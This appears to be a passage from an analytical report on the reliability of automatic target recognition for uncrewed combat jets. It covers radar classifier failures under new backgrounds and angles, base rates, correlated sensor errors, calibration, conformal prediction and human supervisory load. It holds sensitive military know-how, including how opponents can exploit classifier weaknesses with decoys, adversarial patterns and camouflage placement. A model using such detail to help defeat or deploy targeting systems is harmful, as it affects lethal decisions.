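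Pretraining on radar images might help, so Shaya repeated the experiment with SARATR-X, which had been trained to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. It scored about the same as ConvNeXt on whole images. With the vehicle removed, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR and 67.5% on ATRNet-STAR, 4 to 6 points more than ConvNeXt, so it had learned more from the background. This may be because filling in hidden terrain teaches a model a lot about terrain, but nobody has tested that explanation.

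SARATR-X reached only 16.8% in the new scenes. This is weak evidence that it is worse than ConvNeXt, because in tests by ATRNet-STAR's developers SARATR-X scored 19.5% and ConvNeXt 16.5%. But no comparable network in those tests scored above 33.6%.

### Gaps in angle and in the library

A jet will often see a target from a steeper or shallower angle than the aircraft that collected the training images. Radar engineers call the angle at which the sensor looks down the depression angle. It changes both the shadow behind a vehicle and the amount by which the vehicle's top appears to lean towards the aircraft. On flat ground,

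shadow = height ÷ tan(angle)

lean = height × tan(angle)

For a vehicle 2.5 metres high, this gives:

| Depression angle | Shadow | Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 9.3 m | 0.7 m |
| 30° | 4.3 m | 1.4 m |
| 45° | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 60° | 1.4 m | 4.3 m |

Shaya trained networks at one, two or three of these angles and tested them at the others, always with 230 images per vehicle type. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% when tested at that angle. MSTAR's standard test barely measures this effect, because its training and test angles differ by only two degrees.

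The averages combine very different results. Accuracy between 30 and 45 degrees was about 71% in either direction, but no network scored above 41.6% at 60 degrees. This fits the table, where the lean that shifts the vehicle's bright spots grows fastest at steep angles.

Adding training angles did not improve accuracy. At a gap of 15 degrees, networks trained on one, two and three angles averaged 57.9%, 57.5% and 56.3%. The total number of images was fixed, so images from a distant angle replaced more useful ones from a nearby angle. A larger collection might give a different result.

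An air force probably has radar images of its own vehicles from every angle, but of an opponent's newest vehicle from only a few. To imitate such a partial library, Shaya trained networks on 30 vehicle types at both 15 and 60 degrees, and on ten other types at 15 degrees only. Including 60-degree images of the 30 types made the other ten harder to recognise at that angle. The networks correctly labelled 9.0% of the ten types' 60-degree images, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at 60 degrees.

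The networks labeled 89.5% of the images of the ten types as one of the 30 types they had been trained on at 60 degrees, compared with 75% for random guessing. They had apparently learned that any vehicle viewed from that angle must be one of those 30. Accuracy on the 30 types was 68.6%, so a tester who checked only those would have missed the problem. The effect almost vanished when the gap was 15 degrees, where accuracy was 68.6% instead of 71.0%. Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident but doesn't report confidence scores, so a low score might still have given some warning.

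The exact percentages could change with other networks. Most of the results come from one network design and one training recipe, using images that record only the strength of the echo. The background tests also used a limited number of training images, which partly explains why the study's 90.8% on ATRNet-STAR is below the 96.0% that the collection's makers report. The vehicles there are cars, buses, vans and trucks, many of which look alike, so software that only has to tell tanks from trucks might lose less accuracy. The main effects still appeared in every repeated run.

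### Public detectors on military video

Ordinary cameras have the same problem. Liezenga and colleagues tested public detectors on 80 military videos from the European STORE project, and the best average precision was 29.3%. On the strict version of the measure, the best detector scored about 55% on large objects and under 8% on those smaller than 32 by 32 pixels.

The team also trained the detectors further on VisDrone, a set of civilian drone pictures of Chinese towns and suburbs. One detector improved from 17.5% to 27.1% on aerial views but fell from 26.9% to 18.9% on ground views. Training that suits one set of conditions can therefore reduce accuracy in another.

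Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. That is plausible, but they did not test it, because none of the detectors had been trained on military data. The results are a reason for caution about using civilian software unchanged, but they do not show how well a purpose-built system could perform. The comparison between aerial and ground views is also uncertain, because all the aerial footage came from a site in France and all the ground footage came from Norway.

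### When an opponent chooses the conditions

Any overall accuracy figure depends on the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose software correctly labels 95% of tanks in open fields and 40% of tanks at the edge of a wood. If nine tenths of the tanks in the test stand in the open, its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%

An opponent who discovers that the software recognizes tanks less accurately beside a wood will park every tank there, and accuracy will drop to 40% even though the software has not changed.

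Errors that an opponent causes also tend to repeat. If four jets each miss a tank 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, all four will miss it once in 10,000 attempts. If a disguise defeats the software that all four carry, they will probably all miss the tank.

Camouflage hides a target or changes its appearance. It hid 30% of the vehicles from Lincoln Laboratory's 1993 system. Modern networks may do better or worse, but Zhou and colleagues still list camouflage among the conditions that make robust recognition difficult.

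A good enough decoy tank resembles the tanks in the training images, so even a classifier that has learned perfectly what a tank looks like will label it a tank. Better training on real tanks does not remove this error. To tell the two apart, the software needs data on something the decoy does not reproduce, such as heat or movement.

Adversarial patterns are changes calculated to push a particular network towards a wrong answer, and they can be too slight for a person to notice. In the radar tests by Wickramasinghe and colleagues, changes of at most about 3% of the brightness range cut accuracy on MSTAR from 92–98% to 75–84%, even though the team had already trained the networks to resist such changes.

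The test gave the attacker full knowledge of the network and control over every pixel. An opponent in the field would usually have neither, and could alter only the objects on the ground or the signals that reach the radar. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of physical deception, tested its approach on stored MSTAR images, not on a working radar. Results on MSTAR are hard to interpret because networks trained on it may rely on the ground in the images as well as the vehicle. The effect against an operational system could be much smaller, or quite large if the opponent captures a copy of the software.

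### More varied training data

The most direct remedy is to train on more kinds of conditions. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews this approach for Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes. Several of the studies it covers found that making artificial training images more varied often helped more than making them more realistic.

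The number of combinations soon becomes a problem. A collection that covered 72 viewing directions, four depression angles, five kinds of ground, three turret positions, and vehicles with and without external fuel tanks would need

72 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 8,640 images

for each vehicle type, with only one image of each combination. ATRNet-STAR has about 2,400 images per type. (Its published total of 194,324 counts every image twice, in two coordinate systems.) Weather, damage, mud and camouflage would multiply the number again.

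As with simulated flight, variety covers only the differences that someone thought to include, and Hofmeijer and colleagues warn that it does not guarantee coverage of the conditions in which the software will be used. The problem is harder in war because the opponent is looking for a condition that the engineers left out.

### Synthetic images

Simulation can produce images of vehicles that nobody can photograph. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) trained networks entirely on simulated radar images. Most of the team work for Scalian, which developed the Salsa simulator, and the others work for the French defence ministry. They took 3D models of the ten MSTAR vehicles from the internet, without adjusting them to match the vehicles in the test. One graphics card produced 21,600 images in less than ten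 minutes. The networks correctly labelled 86% of the real MSTAR images, compared with almost 71% in an earlier attempt that also used only simulated images.

The same team measured how the ground affects the image of the vehicle itself. Radar pulses bounce between the ground and the vehicle, so a tank shows a different pattern of bright spots on rough ground than on smooth ground. Training that ignored this variation could lower accuracy by more than 4 points. This may also help explain why hiding the background recovered so little accuracy in the ATRNet-STAR experiment, since the ground had already changed the vehicle's echoes.

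The team raised accuracy to 87% by simulating 30 different ground surfaces, for a total of 648,000 images. Using thirty times as many images added about one point, so quantity alone no longer seems to be the main obstacle. In an earlier experiment, Camus, Houssay and colleagues reached almost 88% by combining two simulators that simplify the physics in different ways (*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, 2025).

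A score of 87% may be better evidence that a network recognises vehicles than a score of 99.1%, because the training program varied the simulated background at random and the network could not learn which patch of ground went with which vehicle. The test was still favourable, because the team simulated MSTAR's own radar and only the ten vehicle types in the test. Small changes in test conditions can greatly affect accuracy. Another group reported almost 95% on a different collection with networks trained on simulated images, but Camus and colleagues note that this fell to 66% in a slightly less favourable test.

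For ordinary cameras, a few real photographs make a large difference. Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, trained a detector to find and name 15 types of military vehicle. They combined real photographs with images from a 3D simulation and images from an AI image generator, which they had adapted using the same photographs. The scores are average precision on real photographs:

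| Training images | 8 real photographs per type | 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9% | 83.1% |
| Real and AI-generated | 70.9% | 85.9% |
| Real and simulated | 77.8% | 87.9% |
| All three | 79.1% | 88.4% |

Simulated images alone gave 26.6%, so the detector learned far more from 120 real photographs than from 2,250 simulated ones. Adding simulated images to the real photographs still helped, by about 15 points with eight photographs per type and about 5 points with 24. Real photographs may help by correcting shortcuts the detector learned from flaws in the simulation, but Hofmeijer and colleagues leave the reason open.

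This result is encouraging because an air force could probably find eight photographs of most enemy vehicles. However, the test photographs came from the web and were mostly close-ups, so the results don't show whether synthetic images would help with small objects seen from the air, where the public detectors did worst.

### Separating the vehicle from its background

If the ground around a vehicle misleads a network, engineers can try removing it from the image. This raised accuracy in new scenes by 8 points, but the experiment used the vehicle-marking boxes supplied with the ATRNet-STAR images. A jet on a mission has no such boxes, so its software must find the vehicle's outline.

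Jang, Cho and Kim (2025), in *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion*, built a program that learns to separate target from background in a radar image without hand-drawn outlines. They scored its results against the true divisions, with 0% meaning no better than chance and 100% a perfect match. It scored 43.7% in standard conditions and 30.9% in new scenes, while its closest competitor fell from 36.9% to 25.7%. The method is better than earlier ones, but it is less accurate in new scenes, where separating the target matters most for classification. Jang and colleagues do not report recognition accuracy, so whether the method improves the final label is unknown.

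Cutting the image too closely around the vehicle can also remove its radar shadow, which shows the vehicle's height and outline. In one of the earlier MSTAR studies that Shaya cites, the shadow alone was enough for 77% accuracy.

### Training against altered images

Robust training prepares a network for adversarial patterns. For each training image, the program searches for a small change that greatly increases the network's error, then trains the network to give the correct answer for the altered image. Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained every network in their comparison this way, so their MSTAR figures do not show how much the method helped. On a harder set of ship images, similar networks scored 45% to 55% on unaltered images and 39% to 42% under attack.

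The protection applies to small changes of the kind used in training. A net over a turret changes the image much more, and a decoy does not need to alter an image of a real target. The results under attack also come from one standard attack method, and a stronger method might lower them further.

### Withholding the answer

Shaya proposes a rule that requires no change to the classifier. The jet can measure its depression angle, and engineers know which angles their images of each vehicle type cover. Software can therefore calculate the gap between the current angle and those in the images for every type the object might be, and send the image to an analyst if the gap is large. A simple program can check this as reliably as it checks an altitude limit.

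The rule has to check the gap for more than the label the classifier chose. In the partial-library experiment, most of the wrong labels named vehicles with plenty of images at 60 degrees, so the gap for the chosen label was zero. If the rule checks every possible type instead, one poorly covered vehicle is enough to send every image from that angle to an analyst. To avoid this, engineers would have to let the classifier rule out unlikely types first, but it is least reliable at exactly those angles. The jet also has no instrument that measures how far the ground below differs from the ground in the training images, or how much an opponent has changed a vehicle's appearance.

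## From a target label to an engagement decision

Suppose the recognition software on the uncrewed jet performs in the valley exactly as it did in testing, labeling 90% of the tanks and 5% of the other vehicles "tank". If the valley holds 1,000 vehicles and 20 of them are tanks, the software labels 18 tanks and 49 other vehicles "tank". A "tank" label on the pilot's display is therefore 27% likely to be right, though the pilot might assume it is at least 90% likely.

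### Why most of the labels are wrong

The software labels 90% of the 20 tanks, which makes 18 correct labels. It also labels 5% of the 980 other vehicles, which makes 49 false ones. The share of "tank" labels that are right is therefore

18 ÷ (18 + 49) ≈ 27%

The detection rate gives the chance of a label if the object is a tank, while the pilot needs the chance of a tank if the object has a label. To get from one to the other, the pilot also needs the base rate, which is the share of tanks among all the vehicles. With the same software, the answer changes enormously with the base rate:

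| Tanks among 1,000 vehicles | Correct labels | False labels | Share of labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3% |

A tester whose image collection is half tanks would get the result in the first row, and a pilot over the valley would get the one in the third. *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option* (Laine, 2005), a US Air Force dissertation, describes a "horizontal" and a "vertical" view of a confusion matrix. Engineers take the horizontal view, reading along the rows from what the object is, while warfighters take the vertical view, reading down the columns from the label.

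Nobody can measure the base rate from the jet. If intelligence officers estimate 20 tanks but the true number could be 10 or 40, the share of correct labels could be from 15% to 43%. The software's two rates also depend on how testers count. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on target recognition, explains that testers may excuse the software for missing some targets, such as those under camouflage netting. Excusing these misses raises the detection rate even though the software finds no more tanks.

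### Adding a second sensor

The obvious remedy is to require a second sensor to agree. Suppose the jet also has an infrared camera with the same two rates, and its errors have nothing to do with the radar's. It confirms 90% of the 18 correct labels, or 16.2, and 5% of the 49 false ones, or 2.45. The share of confirmed labels that are right rises to

16.2 ÷ (16.2 + 2.45) ≈ 87%

But the pair misses nearly four tanks instead of two. If the camera makes exactly the same errors as the radar, it confirms all 67 labels and the share stays at 27%.

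Most real pairs fall somewhere between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two language models that judge the same claims, and it holds for any two classifiers that answer yes or no:

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With two false alarm rates of 5%, the chance that both sensors call a harmless vehicle a tank is 0.25% + ρ × 4.75%. If the sensors' misses have the same correlation, the valley gives these results:

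| Correlation between errors | Share of confirmed labels that are right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 1 | 27% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 removes more than half the benefit of the second sensor. Target recognition researchers have known about this for two decades. *Quantifying the correlation effects of fused classifiers* (2004) warned that people who assume independence overestimate how well combined classifiers perform. Schubert (2005) derived corrected hit and false alarm rates in *Quantifying Correlation and Its Effects on System Performance in Classifier Fusion*.

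### Why repeated looks share their errors

Running the same model again is a weak check on its first answer. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) reports a test in which six vision-language models tried to follow a path through a tangled image, three times per image. The models mostly failed on the same images each time. When two runs of a model both failed, they gave the same wrong answer in 42% to 74% of cases, although a huge number of wrong answers were possible. A jet's second image of a target would differ from its first, so a model on a jet should repeat its errors less often than the models in this test did.

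Different models can share errors too, because some images are hard for everyone. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five network designs to classify skin lesions and found 823 images that all five got wrong. If each network's errors had fallen on images at random, the expected number was between zero and three. Six experienced dermatologists got 30% of their diagnoses right on a sample of these images, compared with 66% on images that all five networks had classified correctly. Blur explained some of the difficulty. A human who checks a label against the same poor image may therefore repeat the software's mistake.

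Using networks with very different designs helps make their errors less correlated, at least in small experiments. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) found strong correlations between the errors of similar image networks and only weak ones between unlike designs. They trained on just 2,000 images and did not try to maximise accuracy, so many of the errors may have come from poor training, whose effects vary more between designs than the difficulty of an image does.

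*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of language models and found that the more accurate ones had more highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. When models share errors, voting does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. These were text questions, so the percentages do not carry over to radar, but shared errors could limit voting among radar classifiers in the same way.

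Several aircraft running the same software provide little independent confirmation of a label, because their networks are identical. Viewing the target from another side may correct some errors, but not one caused by a type of tractor that was missing from the training images. Data links can make the problem worse by duplicating reports. If one jet sends its label to both the pilot and a second jet, which passes it on, the pilot receives two reports based on the same observation.

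A different kind of sensor is a better choice. However, Jatho and Kroll (2022), in the US naval journal essay *Artificial Intelligence*, consider it an open question whether combining sensors makes a system harder to deceive. They argue that the number of possible deceptions grows faster than the number of valid inputs, but they do not account for how hard each deception is to carry out. A decoy that must fool both radar and infrared takes more work than one that must fool radar alone.

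### How sure is sure enough

Whether 87% is enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that the object is a target, C_false the cost of attacking something that is not a target, and C_miss the cost of leaving a real target alone. Attacking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Attacking is the less costly choice when

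(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a wrongful engagement counts as 99 times worse than a miss, the threshold is 99 ÷ 100, or 99%. In the valley, one sensor or two independent ones would not reach it, but three independent ones would. Each confirmation multiplies the odds of a tank by 90% ÷ 5%, or 18, so three raise them from 20 to 980 to about 119 to 1, or 99.2%. Requiring all three to confirm would miss about five of the 20 tanks. For a single sensor to reach 99% with the same detection rate, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about one in 5,400.

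The formula also works backwards, so every threshold implies a ratio between the harms of the two mistakes, even if nobody chose it deliberately. An air force that attacked on a single label, at 27%, would be treating a missed tank as nearly three times as bad as a wrongful attack. At 87%, it would be treating a wrongful attack as at most 6.6 times as bad as a miss. An engineer who leaves a score threshold at 0.5 has weighed the two mistakes equally, provided the scores are calibrated.

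Engineers can measure error rates, but it is up to commanders and the governments they answer to to decide how many missed tanks are as bad as one wrongful attack. Those decision-makers are more likely to express their judgment in rules about when to fire than as a number. In Air Force research, Mindrup's *An Investigation of the Effects of Correlation* built a cost function that covered wrong labels and cases where the system declines to answer. Laine avoided explicit costs by starting from the highest error and rejection rates a user would accept. A limit such as "no more than one wrongful attack in 100" is easier for a commander to state and defend, but it still implies a ratio between missed tanks and wrongful attacks.

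Many lawyers would object to any such ratio. Under the formula, destroying enough tanks can offset a wrongful attack, whereas the law of armed conflict forbids attacks directed at civilians whatever the military gain. A single ratio also doesn't suit every target. Missing a missile launcher that is about to fire is much worse than missing a parked supply lorry, but lowering the threshold for launchers endangers every lorry that resembles one. The formula also leaves out a third option, waiting and looking again, which the duty to take precautions may require.

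These objections rule out treating the threshold as permission to attack. They are weaker against using it as a minimum, so that nobody may propose an attack below 99% and every other duty still applies above it. But even a minimum is useful only if the labels to which the software assigns 99% confidence are correct 99% of the time.

### Checking what a score means

To measure calibration, a tester sorts labelled answers into groups by score and compares the average score in each group with the share that were right. These results are invented:

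| Answers | Average score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| 300 | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| 100 | 55% | 55% | 0 points |

Weighted by the number of answers, the average gap is 7.5 points. Engineers call this the expected calibration error.

A small calibration gap does not make the scores useful. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, note that a weather forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated if that chance matches the yearly average. Similarly, if 2% of the vehicles in the valley were tanks, software that gave every vehicle a 2% chance of being a tank would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find the tanks.

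The highest scores matter most for an attack, and they are the hardest to check. If the scores are accurate, a hundred answers scored at 99% should include about one error. But a system that is right only 97% of the time would still produce one error or none in about a fifth of tests that size.

Engineers can often correct overconfidence by dividing a network's raw values by a constant before they calculate the scores. Dividing by two would reduce the combine harvester's tank score from 84% to 63% and leave the label unchanged. However, engineers choose the constant using labelled images, so the correction is reliable only when new images resemble them.

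In new conditions, calibration can fail along with accuracy, as it did in the Air Force test where software was about 90% confident but only 25% accurate. The network calculates its score from features that separated the classes in training, without checking whether they still do. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with unfamiliar objects, which can receive unjustifiably high confidence when they resemble a known class.

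A change in the base rate also breaks calibration, even if every tank looks as it did in training. Suppose half the training images showed tanks and the network gives an object a well-calibrated 95% probability of being a tank, or odds of 19 to 1. In the valley, where there are 49 other vehicles for every tank, the same image supports odds of only 19 to 49, or 28%. Engineers can build in this correction if they know roughly what proportion of the vehicles will be tanks.

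Valentin and colleagues supplement the scores with a geometric check. Their landing system finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image, estimates how uncertain each position is, and checks whether any possible aircraft position could produce those corners, given the runway's known shape. In tests with artificial errors that misplaced the far end of the runway by 184 metres, the check clearly separated good answers from bad ones. It gets weaker as the errors at the corners become more correlated, and it cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. A jet could similarly check a supposed tank by measuring its length, but a full-sized decoy would pass.

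### Sets of answers and no answer

Conformal prediction offers a mathematical guarantee without requiring the network's scores to be calibrated. The software gives a set of possible labels instead of one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the basic procedure, which works with any classifier. For a 90% guarantee with 99 labelled images that played no part in training, it goes like this:

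1. For each image, subtract the score of the true class from one. A large result means the network did badly.
2. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.80.
3. For each new image, keep every class with a score of at least 1 − 0.80, or 0.20.

A vehicle with scores of 55% for tank, 35% for truck and 10% for clutter gets the set "tank or truck". If the new images come from the same conditions as the 99, the set will contain the true class at least 90% of the time on average.

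That average can hide frequent errors on particular labels. The valley software makes 51 mistakes on 1,000 vehicles, 49 false labels and two missed tanks, so it is right about 95% of the time. It would meet a 90% guarantee with one answer per vehicle, but only 27% of its "tank" answers would be right. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) report a real case with skin images. The guarantee held overall, but the sets contained the true answer too rarely for melanoma and more often than necessary for harmless moles. They also warn that the guarantee does not cover the accuracy of sets with just one label, which a pilot would most want to act on. With only two classes, many of the other sets will be "tank or not a tank", which is always true and therefore useless.

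The guarantee also lapses when conditions change. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks on tissue images from three hospitals. On images from two other hospitals, the sets contained the true answer less often than guaranteed. Changing only the proportions of the classes also broke the guarantee. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored it, but an air force would need images from the new battlefield, and someone would have to establish what each vehicle in them was.

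The loss of coverage can be severe. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of data from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, models with a 90% coverage target achieved 84% to nearly 100% in validation and 12% to 100% afterwards. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, reduced such losses without new labels, but did so with larger, less informative prediction sets.

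Abstention, in which the software answers only when its score passes a limit, is closer to what a pilot needs. Engineers can choose the limit so that, with high probability, at least a stated share of the answers will be right. Mehrtens and colleagues recommend this over one-label conformal sets, but it takes a lot of data. In their tests, raising the limit past a certain point lowered the accuracy they could guarantee, because too few answers were left to measure it. For attacks, engineers would need a guarantee for the "tank" answers alone, which are a small part of the total.

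This guarantee also depends on familiar conditions. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) treats five of the ten MSTAR vehicle types as unknown and warns that a method that rejects one set of unknown vehicles may not reject another. An enemy can also exploit abstention by making tanks look unusual enough that the software does not label them.

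### What else identifies a target

Before an attack, armed forces require positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the object is a legitimate target. A class label is only part of that identification. As Jatho and Kroll put it, a person who recognises a target also works out why the object might be one, whereas a classifier matches patterns.

Location changes the base rate, and therefore how likely a label is to be correct. Suppose 500 of the valley's vehicles are around farms, with two tanks among them, and the other 500 are along a wood near the front, with 18. A "tank" label is right about 7% of the time at a farm and about 40% by the wood, although the software and its scores are the same. Intelligence, such as an intercepted radio message from a tank unit, can refine the estimate further, but it counts as separate evidence only if it comes from a separate source.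 A report of tanks in the valley adds nothing if an analyst based it on the jet's own labels.

Friend-or-foe systems send a coded radio challenge, and friendly aircraft answer automatically. A valid answer is strong evidence of a friend, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, since airliners and friendly jets with broken equipment do not answer either. If 95% of friendly jets answer and no enemy does, silence is 20 times as likely from an enemy as from a friendly jet. If the ship's own equipment has failed and receives no answers, silence is equally likely from both, so it does not help tell them apart.

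This kind of failure contributed to the cruiser USS Gettysburg shooting down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, as the jet returned to its carrier. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos: how the Navy shot down its own jet* (2025) reports that the friend-or-foe system and the data link had both been failing for weeks. According to The Washington Times (2025), operators who had just come on shift did not know about the friend-or-foe fault, and the returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. Investigators found that "multiple data points" should have shown the jets were friendly. Both crew members ejected and survived, and a missile fired at a second jet deactivated before it could hit. The Navy also blamed a lack of joint training and said the ship's crew did not challenge one another forcefully enough. The operators had more evidence available than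 they used, so another source would not necessarily have saved the jet.

An object's behaviour helps identify it when the behaviour is attributed to the right object. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Jatho and Kroll recount that the ship's combat system had reassigned the airliner's tracking number to a fighter far away. When someone asked what the aircraft with that number was doing, an operator correctly answered that it was a descending fighter. That answer contributed to the decision to fire on the airliner.

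Rules of engagement, the orders that set out when a force may fire, determine how much of this evidence an attack requires. They might require two independent kinds of identification, or forbid attacks in part of the valley. A commander can also use them to require more certainty near a town than in open desert, which isn't possible with a single score threshold.

### When the label is right and the attack is wrong

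Even a perfect classifier would not settle some of the hardest questions, such as whether an attack is lawful. Suppose the object in the valley is an enemy tank, but its crew has climbed out and surrendered. The radar image shows the same bright spots as before, and "tank" is still the correct label, but an attack on the crew would be unlawful. Radar cannot show that a cloth on the turret is white. A camera might, if the cloth fills more than a pixel or two, but software that only classifies vehicles has no label for surrender.

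The tank may also be parked beside a house with a family inside. Civilians nearby do not always rule out an attack, but someone has to judge whether the harm to them would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That judgment depends on who is in the house, what the weapon would do to it and how much destroying this tank matters, none of which the classifier estimates.

A rough calculation shows how little a better classifier can do about this. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the object is a tank, a 95% chance that a tank in this area is an enemy one still in the fight, and a 90% chance that no civilians are close enough to be hurt. If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is

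0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 85%

A classifier that never made a mistake would raise the result by less than one point.

The answers can also change after the decision. A crew may surrender, or a bus may stop beside the tank, while the weapon is already on its way. The strike can then be averted only if someone notices and the weapon can still receive an order to turn away, which an unguided bomb cannot do during a 30-second fall.

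## What a human supervisor can check

A pilot who directs uncrewed jets has to watch how they behave and decide whether to approve the attacks they propose. The pilot can see on a map when a jet turns the wrong way, and can usually order it back. But a wrong target label looks just like a right one on the display, and nobody can undo an attack after the weapon has hit.

### How many aircraft one person can watch

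Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* defines fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate at the same time. Estimating it requires measuring neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a person can leave a robot alone before its work drops below an acceptable standard. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to put it right.

aircraft per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

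Suppose a pilot can leave a patrolling jet alone for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds to give it new instructions. In that time the pilot can instruct ten other jets, so the estimate is that one pilot can supervise 11. If the pilot can leave each jet alone for only 20 seconds during an intercept, and each needs 20 seconds of attention, the estimate is 2.

According to *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007), the formula assumes that vehicles need help one at a time and that the person responds immediately and always attends to the right vehicle. But in combat, a single event can affect every jet at once. If an enemy radar switches on and four jets each need 30 seconds of replanning, the last one waits 90 seconds, during which it flies more than 22 kilometres at 250 metres per second.

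Under the formula, the person is also busy every second, because 11 jets at 30 seconds each fill the whole 330-second cycle. Earlier studies found that people perform significantly worse once they are busy more than 70% of the time, and that limit would reduce the estimate to seven jets. A fighter pilot also has an aircraft to fly, and one who could spare only a fifth of their time would manage two jets.

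In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) tested 12 people in a simulator to measure the delays that the formula ignores. Nine had piloting experience, about 120 flight hours on average, but none had operated drones in service. Each person supervised four drones on a mission against air defences. The drones followed planned routes by themselves, but the person had to change the plan when something unexpected happened, which was seven times in an easier half-hour session and 13 times in a harder one.

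Some drones waited because the person was busy with another one. More often, the person had not noticed that anything was wrong. A drone might fly into a defended area, or circle over a target that the person had forgotten to attack. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

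aircraft per person = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The estimate for the patrol falls from 11 to 5 with 45 seconds of waiting. In the experiment, the estimates for the harder session fell by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software supported the person.

More support was not always better. One version of the software showed upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to spread the work, but people who used it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. The smallest drop, 36%, came with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the person objected within 30 seconds. That version required less attention partly because it removed the need for human consent, a requirement the US Air Force says it will keep. Only three people used each version, so the ranking is uncertain.

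This experiment also used four identical drones, which made the team simpler than a real one might be. Nehme and Cummings point out that switching between different vehicles or tasks takes extra time because the person has to recall a different situation. In their computer model, a mixed team could still do better than a uniform one if it kept the person less busy.

*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) explains that giving one order to a whole group also saves time, and cites earlier work in which one person commanded 8 to 12 robots. If a 30-second order directs four jets, the pilot spends only 7.5 seconds on each, but a mistake in the order sends all four to the wrong place.

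### When a surprise is not a mistake

Watching a jet helps only if the pilot can tell good behaviour from bad. *A Rulebook for Surprises* (Search, 2026) describes how hard that was in flight tests. Search, a test pilot, was the first in the Air Force to operate a collaborative combat aircraft, the YFQ-42A. The first time the new autonomy software flew one of these jets, it had to hold an altitude and a speed and work out which way to turn to stay inside an area on a map. It made an inappropriate turn, so Search ordered a heading the team had planned beforehand, to reduce the risk of a collision.

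A human or an ordinary autopilot would have found this task easy, and stepping in was clearly right. Pilots learn to treat any surprise from a machine as a fault. But the Air Force is paying for software that can find solutions its operator did not think of, so some surprises will be improvements. Search gives the example of a patrol area that loses one corner. A human would barely change the route, while the software might stop following the boundary and cut across to cover more ground.

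It is hard to judge when to override a decision that looks surprising. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software makes ten serious mistakes in 1,000 tasks, and every one surprises the pilot. It also surprises the pilot in 10% of the 990 tasks that it does well. The pilot then sees 109 surprises, of which only about 9% are mistakes. Overriding every surprise would prevent all ten mistakes but also discard 99 good decisions. Near other aircraft that is worthwhile, because a collision is far worse than a poor patrol. Far from anyone else, it could lose much of the benefit of using the software.

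Search recommends that the Air Force write a manual for supervising this kind of software on any aircraft. Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes on flying the new jets, but Search finds no guidance on how to tell an unexpected but clever action from a fault. The manual would rate each task by how hard it is for the software, which may have little to do with how hard it is for a person. Software trained to support ground troops inside rectangular areas might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to the same support work in an irregular area. Simulator tests would show how reliably the software performs each task.

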